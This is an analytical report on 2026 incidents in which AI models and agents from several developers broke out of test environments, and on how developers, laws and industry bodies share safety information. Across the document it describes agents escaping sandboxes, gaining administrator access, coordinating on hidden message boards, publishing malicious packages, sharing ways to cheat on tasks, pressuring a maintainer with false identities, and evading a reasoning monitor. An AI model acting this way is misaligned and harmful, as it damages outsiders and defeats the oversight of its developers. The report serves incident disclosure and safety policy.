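By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and edited the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown single pieces of evidence without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to classify the systems as real. When the researchers reran the research model that had stopped by itself in July, it usually carried on, so its stopping in July may have been luck.

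Anthropic now says the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. It regrets drawing strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote, and attributes the mistake partly to wanting to publish quickly.

A competitor that read only the July post might have sealed its test environments and left its training unchanged. The post was still useful, because competitors could learn from it about the problem with test environments, which was easier to fix, six weeks before Anthropic understood the problem with training.

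### One scenario or three

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the breaches to a single evaluation scenario and describes the later disclosures as the same issue Anthropic had revealed. Anthropic counted three incidents in July, each in a different scenario. The two accounts can be partly reconciled because Irregular focuses on the exercise whose fictional company shared a name with a real one, which affected several of its customers' models. But a single fault can cause many break-ins, and Irregular doesn't say how many there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused it of making several compromises sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

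Irregular says it gave models the internal addresses where they would find the target, while Anthropic says its instructions did not limit where Claude could search. Both may be true, since telling a model where to look does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

The most important disagreement is over whether the models' behavior was part of the problem. Irregular sees nothing particularly notable in how any of them behaved, because the real company had poor security and most leading models could have broken in. If Irregular is right, a developer needs only to close the connection and check the names. Anthropic's experiments suggest that developers also need to change how they train their models.

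Irregular says it timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until five weeks later. Irregular says it had informed the developers concerned in late July. On 7 August, a reporter asked Irregular whether the problem had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that a spokesperson declined to answer because the investigation was continuing. Irregular may have had no right to name its clients, but it could have said that there were others.

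### RubyGems and OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents could do before they attacked Hugging Face. CyberScoop reports that in mid-May the agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal software service, and that by 26 May some agents had reached the internet through it. An OpenAI team noticed the notes at about that time. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents gained administrator rights over the service on 26 June, and on 4 July their heavy use put it out of action. By 8 July OpenAI had rebuilt it with tighter controls, but agents got back onto the internet the same day. The attack on Hugging Face began the next day. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Fortune (2026)).

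Among the earliest of these incidents was one involving RubyGems, a service programmers use to share packages of code. OpenAI's agents began uploading malicious packages there on 5 May and published more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems accuse des agents d'OpenAI d'avoir lancé une attaque massive*. RubyGems had to close registration to new users for four days. OpenAI had asked the agents to fill in spreadsheets and write reports without full internet access, and they had used RubyGems as a makeshift web browser. The material they fetched included public British council documents.

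Security companies treated the flood as a conventional attack and named it GemStuffer. One analyst suspected AI because of the speed and the file names, but at first nobody connected it with a developer (Infobae, *Todos buscaron al hacker durante cuatro meses*, 2026). Researchers from Nightingale Collective, a small non-profit group, eventually linked it to OpenAI. They noticed that many files had "OAI" in their names, and that the agents had used the same web links as other agents already known to be OpenAI's. The group published its evidence on 11 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident that day (Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*).

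OpenAI knew about the attack by September, when the researchers contacted it, but no public evidence shows when it first knew. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems before then. He thinks either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face breach, or it had found the attack and kept quiet, and he considers both explanations bad.

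Another incident makes it plausible that OpenAI stayed silent about the RubyGems attack. In May and June, OpenAI's agents used a neglected German wiki to share ways to cheat on their tasks. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses viewed the site, so the researchers infer that employees discovered it and shut the agents down (Fortune (2026)). Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that OpenAI chose not to disclose this episode until Reuters reported it. If the researchers are right, OpenAI knew by early summer that its agents had reached an outside site in the same weeks as the RubyGems attack. That doesn't prove that it knew about RubyGems, but it would have given the company a good reason to check.

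On 12 May the agents tried to exploit a flaw that could have let them publish code under other users' names. RubyGems discovered the flaw only in July, and could have fixed it about two months sooner if OpenAI had warned it promptly. RubyGems found no evidence that the attempt succeeded but cannot rule it out. OpenAI says it could not verify the attempt.

### Whether a developer should announce a breach

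Google had decided not to announce its cases. It told the Wall Street Journal that they were not a failure of the model, because Gemini stopped once it recognised that it was inside real services. It also said that the break-ins did not need to be disclosed publicly because they had done no harm (Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). Google had made sure the three companies knew about the break-ins and had notified the authorities.

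This has some merit. By August, every developer that read the news knew about the open connection, so another announcement would have taught them little about it. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the separate disclosures made a problem at one supplier look like four developers losing control of four models. Google may reasonably have wanted to avoid adding to that impression.

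Google's claim about the model is weaker. Anthropic's research model had also stopped by itself, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it. Other developers cannot tell whether Gemini stops more reliably, because Google did not identify the model. Anthropic built a test from the Hugging Face attack, but developers cannot do the same with incidents they have not heard about. A rule that only harmful incidents need reporting also excludes near misses, which aviation's reporting system exists mainly to collect.

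Sydney Von Arx, who runs Nightingale, says that AI companies are not open enough about what happens inside them. OpenAI wrote on 5 September that it was time to set standards for when and how it shares incidents in which agents go beyond what it intended. The post came the day after Nightingale revealed the wiki episode and six days before OpenAI's responsibility for the RubyGems attack became public.

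The companies disagree about which incidents are worth announcing. Anthropic published the cases of unauthorised access that it found, whereas Google considered whether anyone had been harmed. OpenAI emphasised what its agents were trying to do, and said they had used RubyGems, a public code library, for "benign tasks". Infobae objects that a company with thousands of training runs has an interest in judging accidents by intention rather than effect. RubyGems went four days without new registrations, which should have made the incident worth announcing by either Anthropic's or Google's standard.

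A warning would have helped most in the spring. If Anthropic had spotted the open connection in January, or Google in May, Irregular could have closed it before many of the later break-ins. Google may not have known about its cases until Irregular contacted it in July. If so, its failure to notice them in May did other developers far more harm than its silence in August.

### What the companies changed

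Anthropic made the most detailed changes public. It paused its hacking tests, and also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It added software that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test, ends the run and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these rules:

- Run tests without internet access by default, and confirm before each test that the environment is sealed.
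- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test, and check that the task is possible, since models tend to look elsewhere when it isn't.
- Tell the model what it must not do. "You should not access the internet" is an instruction, while "You do not have internet access" is a claim that may turn out to be false.
- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside the permitted targets.

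In a re-creation of the July incidents, the Claude model Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic also tested its monitoring software on the original transcripts. The new blocking software reliably caught such behaviour. A second monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated.

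Knowing a lesson did not always prevent the mistake. Anthropic also admitted that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it already worked hard to avoid because the practice may teach a model to hide what it is really doing.

The other developers published less about their changes. Google said it had worked with Irregular to change the testing process. Meta said it was investigating, and OpenAI promised to continue a broader review of what its agents had done in training and evaluation. Irregular disabled the faulty test. It said it was expanding manual checks of what models do and planning to recheck fictional names before every run, and it promised a white paper on safe testing.

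Irregular seems to have kept its main customers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would keep working with it. Like airlines after the 737 MAX crashes, they had few other suppliers. There is also little sign that the breaches hurt the developers' own business. Anthropic filed in late October to sell shares to the public, and thezvi noted in that week's newsletter, *AI #192*, that the company's growth had picked up again after a new model.

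### A further incident and the outside reviews

Another breach began four days after OpenAI's announcement. From 25 to 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5 with the usual filters off and deliberately gave it internet access. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model mistook a stranger's software project for part of the exercise and tried to add harmful code to it. When the project's maintainer refused, the model created false identities to pressure him. He refused again, and the run ended at its time limit.

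Anthropic discovered its own three incidents the day before this test started and published them two days after it ended. Publishing within a week is quick by the standards of most industries, but AISI would still have had no public warning during the test that Claude might attack outsiders.

Anthropic and AISI released their analyses on 23 October. When Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from a point just before the attack, the model attacked in 83 per cent of reruns. This fell to 13 per cent when a note warned that real people could suffer. Once an attack was under way, the model abandoned it in 2 per cent of reruns, or 5 per cent if the researchers inserted explicit proof that the developers were real. Three other models started the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of reruns (Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). AISI noted that other models had also carried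 out unauthorised attacks of this type in simulations.

METR has become the main outside investigator of these events. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack. METR also published one. According to Infobae, up to 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board they had built inside OpenAI without anyone knowing. In September, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information with it.

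The terms of such reviews have also improved. In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's latest risk report under an older agreement, which let Anthropic veto publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed no conclusions, but they had seen only the report itself. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced that six METR employees would get roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They may publish without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). METR also tested how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and thezvi's newsletter said in late October that there was "more work left to do".

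The initial eight weeks of METR's investigation at Anthropic ended in early November. On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that this study was separate from the investigation of the breaches. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents, so Anthropic's own account is still the most detailed explanation of why Claude attacked real companies.

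## How AI developers now share safety information

In the summer of 2026, developers learned about each other's breaches mainly from public announcements and from their shared contractor, Irregular. Yet the largest American developers had agreed more than a year earlier to share safety information privately, and California and the European Union already required them to report some incidents.

### The Frontier Model Forum

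Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the three kinds of information it covers:

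- flaws in a model, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that make it ignore its restrictions
- threats from people who try to steal a model or tamper with it
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could do large-scale harm, such as hacking, helping to make biological weapons or acting autonomously

Members may use the information they receive for only nine safety and security purposes, such as testing models, detecting attacks and planning for incidents. This restriction should make developers less afraid that competitors will use their information to build better products, although violations would be hard to prove.

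The agreement leaves out most of the harms that have led to lawsuits. A chatbot that flatters its users, or that a lonely teenager comes to depend on, fits none of the three categories. A leaky test environment is a borderline case, because the agreement covers flaws in models and part of the fault lay in the contractor's network. Two companies that mattered in 2026, xAI and Irregular, are also not members. xAI released an image tool without restrictions its competitors already had.

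Little is publicly known about how members use the agreement. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* described the details as unclear. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also planned to try sharing with outside developers. In May it said the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

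The Forum has not said how many warnings members have sent, or given an example of one company avoiding the kind of accident another had. NASA's reporting system for pilots published such totals within months of opening, and the Forum could do the same without revealing confidential information.

### Copied models and members' own mistakes

The Forum's best-documented use is against competitors who copy its members' models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than training it without them. Companies often distil their own models, but American developers accuse several Chinese companies of distilling theirs without permission. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about such attempts.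 OpenAI confirmed it was taking part. According to one person familiar with the findings, American officials think unauthorised copying costs the developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

One argument for this work is safety, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards against misuse. But the members also have a direct commercial interest in it. A copier blocked by one developer can move on to the next, so each developer gains if all of them can recognise it. The company that reports a copier is the victim and has little to lose by reporting it.

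A developer that reports its own mistake gets much less in return, because it bears the legal and commercial risk while its competitors benefit. It gains only if they are equally open about their own mistakes, and they may not be.

Suppose three developers each make one instructive mistake a year, and each lesson is worth 4 to each of the other two. A developer that reports its mistake loses 3 in legal work and risk. If all three report, each gains 8 and loses 3, for a net gain of 5 a year. A developer that hides its mistakes gains the full 8 a year until the others find out and stop telling it anything. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, reporting is better only if the chance that the others find out is above 6 per cent a year. If the loss from reporting is 6 instead of 3, the chance has to be above 30 per cent.

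So a government can encourage sharing either by reducing the disadvantages of reporting or by making concealment easier to detect. Concealment is currently hard to detect. Outside researchers took four months to connect the attack on RubyGems with OpenAI, and the victims of Anthropic's intrusions had not noticed them.

There is no public evidence that a Forum member has used the agreement to warn the others about its own accident, although one may have done so in confidence. At least one useful warning seems not to have been given. Anthropic began searching its records in July because of OpenAI's public announcement, about eight weeks after a team at OpenAI had noticed agents leaving messages for each other. A private warning in late May could have started that search before the attack on Hugging Face.

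### What the law requires

Three laws require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents to a government. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report, and a code of practice adds the deadlines. Most of the large developers have signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
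| What a developer must report | Death or injury caused by a stolen model or by loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows such a risk has grown | A list close to California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
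| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (5 for a cybersecurity breach) |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Do other developers see it? | Only an anonymous yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Not routinely, though the office will publish yearly reports | Not routinely |

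California sets a high threshold for compulsory reporting. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a non-profit that studies AI policy, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold. About 700 agents had broken into another company, but nobody was injured. The clause about deception looks more relevant, since the agents had bypassed OpenAI's controls, but it applies only if their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer therefore may not have to tell the state that it lost control of its agents, even if this lasted for days.

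OpenAI notified the European authorities about the attack involving Hugging Face. But GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation of an incident, or require developers to share what they learned with the industry. Even if OpenAI had sent the Commission a complete explanation of the attack, Anthropic and Google would have had no right to read it.

Reports under the three laws are meant to alert a government that something has gone badly wrong. None of the laws was written mainly to help developers learn from each other. American reactor operators send similar reports to the NRC, but they also share lessons between plants through INPO. AI developers' closest equivalent to INPO is the Forum, which relies on voluntary sharing.

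Developers can also read public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which has gathered reports of harm from AI since 2020. It relies largely on news stories. A journalist can write about a chatbot's advice to a teenager because the family has the transcript, but will seldom hear about a failure in a closed test. The database is therefore more useful for problems that have already attracted attention than for near misses inside a company.

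### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI argues that the current rules allow important incidents to go unreported and their lessons to stay inside one company. The table lists GovAI's seven recommendations to lawmakers alongside events that the recommendations might have changed.

| Recommendation | An event it might have changed |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Google kept its break-ins private because they had done no harm |
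| Include incidents during training, testing and internal use | All the breaches of 2026 happened before release or inside a developer |
| Require independent investigation of the most serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI and Anthropic chose to invite METR |
| Make it easier to trace an AI agent to its developer | RubyGems did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which records developers must keep | Anthropic could search its old tests only because it had kept the transcripts |
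| Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly | OpenAI did not disclose its agents' use of a German wiki until Reuters reported it |
| Require plans to correct failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Other developers know little about what OpenAI, Google and Meta changed |

The most disputed point is whether to require reports of near misses. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, but found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses are better shared voluntarily. It warns that broad rules could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and that companies will share less with each other if sharing might create a legal duty to report.

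Whether its first objection holds depends on how the rule defines a reportable incident. A rule covering every transcript that Anthropic's software flagged as suspicious would be useless, because there were millions. A rule covering only cases where a model got into an outsider's system without permission would have produced four reports. The agency could also use a fairly loose definition, since NASA handles far more aviation reports than that.

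The second objection is stronger. A developer that tells the Forum about a near miss gives five other companies evidence that it knew of something reportable. If the report could lead to a fine, the developer's lawyers will advise it to say nothing to either body. The legal protection GovAI proposes follows the same principle as the FAA's leniency towards pilots who report to NASA. However, a company that profits from taking risks may deserve less leniency than a pilot who makes a mistake while tired. Limiting the protection to honest mistakes reported within a few days would reduce that problem.

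### Reasons for keeping quiet

Companies have several reasons for not telling competitors about their failures, and liability is probably the most serious. If one developer warns another that the other's model is dangerous, the warning becomes evidence that the second developer knew about the danger. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that Elon Musk has said a company that released a model after such a warning would face "enormous" liability. Ehsan concludes that voluntary testing by rivals may not last, because the first company to accept it takes on a legal risk that the others avoid.

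Staying silent about a fault gives a company only limited protection. American courts can order it to hand over internal messages, so any in which staff discussed the fault can become evidence. Regulators may also investigate a company that has disclosed nothing. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. Lawmakers can also help companies learn from each other's failures while keeping them liable for harm. American law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the families of crash victims can still sue an airline while its competitors learn the cause from the report.

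Antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreements that restrict competition, is a weaker excuse for not sharing safety information. People familiar with the Forum's work told the Hindustan Times that companies were limiting what they shared about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because information about who is copying a model through distillation concerns customers and competitors, while a description of a failed test need not.

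Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. At that time, Congress was unlikely to pass any of the AI proposals before the end of the year.

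Officials doubt that companies need the exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep out new competitors. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The two agencies had already said in 2014 that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, but that statement does not bind private parties, who could still sue.

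The legal risk grows when developers discuss release dates, investment or how fast to improve their models. In the European diesel case, the Commission punished the carmakers' agreement not to compete on cleaner exhaust, but it accepted some of their technical cooperation, including joint work on software to control the dose of cleaning fluid. By analogy, a developer should be able to tell competitors why its test environment leaked. An agreement among developers to postpone their next models would be much harder to defend, even if it made everyone safer.

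Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to withhold only some lessons. A developer can advise others to check that a test has no internet connection without revealing anything valuable. Anthropic's later finding that flawed training tasks can make a model willing to do harm concerns the methods developers most want to protect, but Anthropic described its experiment without publishing the tasks.

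Outside evaluators have faced the same conflict. Amodei and OpenAI promised in September that evaluators working inside their companies could publish independently. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that sources told Reuters the companies were, as late as 5 October, seeking strict control over what these evaluators published. Anthropic says this does not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

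One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working inside two AI developers at the same time. This would protect secrets, but it would also remove one of the best ways for developers to learn from each other's mistakes. METR, for example, can compare OpenAI's breach with Anthropic's because it has worked on both, and INPO borrows inspectors from other reactor operators to spread lessons in the same way. Banning evaluators from passing on commercial information would do less damage than banning them from working for both companies.

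Security is more often a reason to delay publishing safety information than to withhold it. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards before anyone has blocked it would help criminals. Software researchers usually tell the maker privately first and publish later, often after about 90 days. Such a warning would have helped RubyGems.

Bad publicity is the weakest of the reasons not to report through a confidential channel, since the public does not have to learn of the report. It matters more for public disclosure, although developers do not seem to have lost much business because of the 2026 breaches.

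### Safety research that stays inside the company

AI developers learn about dangers from research as well as from accidents, but a developer's competitors can use only the findings it publishes. Some of the evidence that developers hold research back concerns Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could delay commercially valuable ones by six months. An employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publication might have looked hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected company time to respond.

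These are claims by unnamed people about one company, so they do not show how common the practice is. Outsiders cannot count the papers a company never publishes, but they can look for gaps in what it does publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading companies and six American universities. It found that the companies increasingly studied models before release and paid less attention to problems that appear in use. The companies may have done less research on these problems or kept it private, but either way other developers cannot learn from it.

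Developers reply that some safety research is dangerous to publish, and they are partly right. To test whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, researchers need realistic questions and a way to recognise a useful answer. Publishing both could help people who want to make such a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum has used its agreement to develop material for reducing biological and cyber risks, and plans to distribute some tools that it considers too sensitive for public release.

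This reply supports limiting who can read the information, which a body like the Forum can do. It does not apply to a comparison showing that one company's model is less safe than another's. Such a paper would mainly harm sales. Customers would be among those who learned the most from it, because they otherwise struggle to judge safety.

Developers have also published safety research that was clearly useful to their competitors. In March 2025, OpenAI showed that punishing a model for writing down its intention to cheat can teach it to cheat without writing that intention down. In July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Anthropic already knew of this danger when it accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning.

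### Testing each other's models

A competitor's tests may find what a developer's own tests miss. In the early summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. They published the results on the same day that August. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, which OpenAI had not tested for before its April update.

Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) judged two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. They were more worried about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer when they were unsure of a fact, up to 70 per cent of the time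 in one set of tests. This avoided many errors but made the models less useful.

OpenAI added that GPT-5, which it had just released, was much better on sycophancy and several other problems. OpenAI had probably finished most of that work before the two companies compared results, so GPT-5 is poor evidence that either learned from the exercise. It is more certain that each company benefited from seeing which questions the other thought worth asking.

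In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a more formal arrangement for stress-testing each other's models. Mint describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would get access to the other's commercial models through the API that ordinary software developers use, and would promise not to keep the other's data. Unreleased models were excluded, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the original report. The agreement would therefore have done little to prevent breaches like those of 2026, several of which involved unreleased models.

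Reports differ on what became of the talks. Mint described them in September as still under way, but the Chinese summary dates them to earlier in the year. The Information titled its original report *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, which suggests that they came close without finishing. Ehsan, repeating a podcast, says the companies reached the contract stage and then gave up for unknown reasons. Neither company appears to have announced an agreement by December.

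Ehsan suggests that copying was one obstacle, since a tester who asks a model enough questions can use the answers to train a competing model. A promise to delete the data would help if each company believed the other. But both companies already sell access to these models, so a dishonest competitor could get many of the same answers by paying for access.

Musk went much further in September, proposing that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies test each other's models before release. He argued that competitors would be more likely to find problems than a company testing its own models. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that, by his own account, none of xAI's rivals had accepted. Competitors would have a motive to look hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them if a warning could delay a rival's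 release, so the scheme would need somebody neutral to settle disputes.

### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that might help AI developers share safety information. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on common standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and are now modelling the organisation on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

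*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article by 李 based on reporting by The Information, describes the new body more fully. It would support outside testing before release, decide how developers should report safety and security incidents, and approve auditors. It would also work out how companies should keep the safety promises they have already made. The founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to the government's testing centre. Meta and most developers of freely downloadable models were not expected to be among the first companies it assessed.

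The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported hopes of launching the group at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The three companies do not appear to have launched it by December.

FINRA would be hard to copy. American law requires almost every broker who deals with the public to join it, and it can fine members or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it and must approve its rules. The AI companies plan to start without any of this. If a developer disliked a ruling, it could leave and keep selling its models. INPO couldn't close a reactor either, but its members knew that the NRC could.

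The White House Accord of September 2026 does not provide that backing, because it carries no penalties and no agency supervises it. Its signatories agree to meet regularly to develop standards and good practice, according to The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It does bring xAI into regular safety discussions with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which the Forum has not done.

On 28 October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international trial of AI incident reporting, citing aviation as an example (The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*). Countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to share about each, then work out how to exchange the information securely. Wong wants to include near misses noticed by governments and businesses that use AI. Existing rules may not cover these. Users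 have less to lose than a developer does from reporting that the developer's product failed, and a hospital or bank that uses several companies' models can warn all of them about the same fault.
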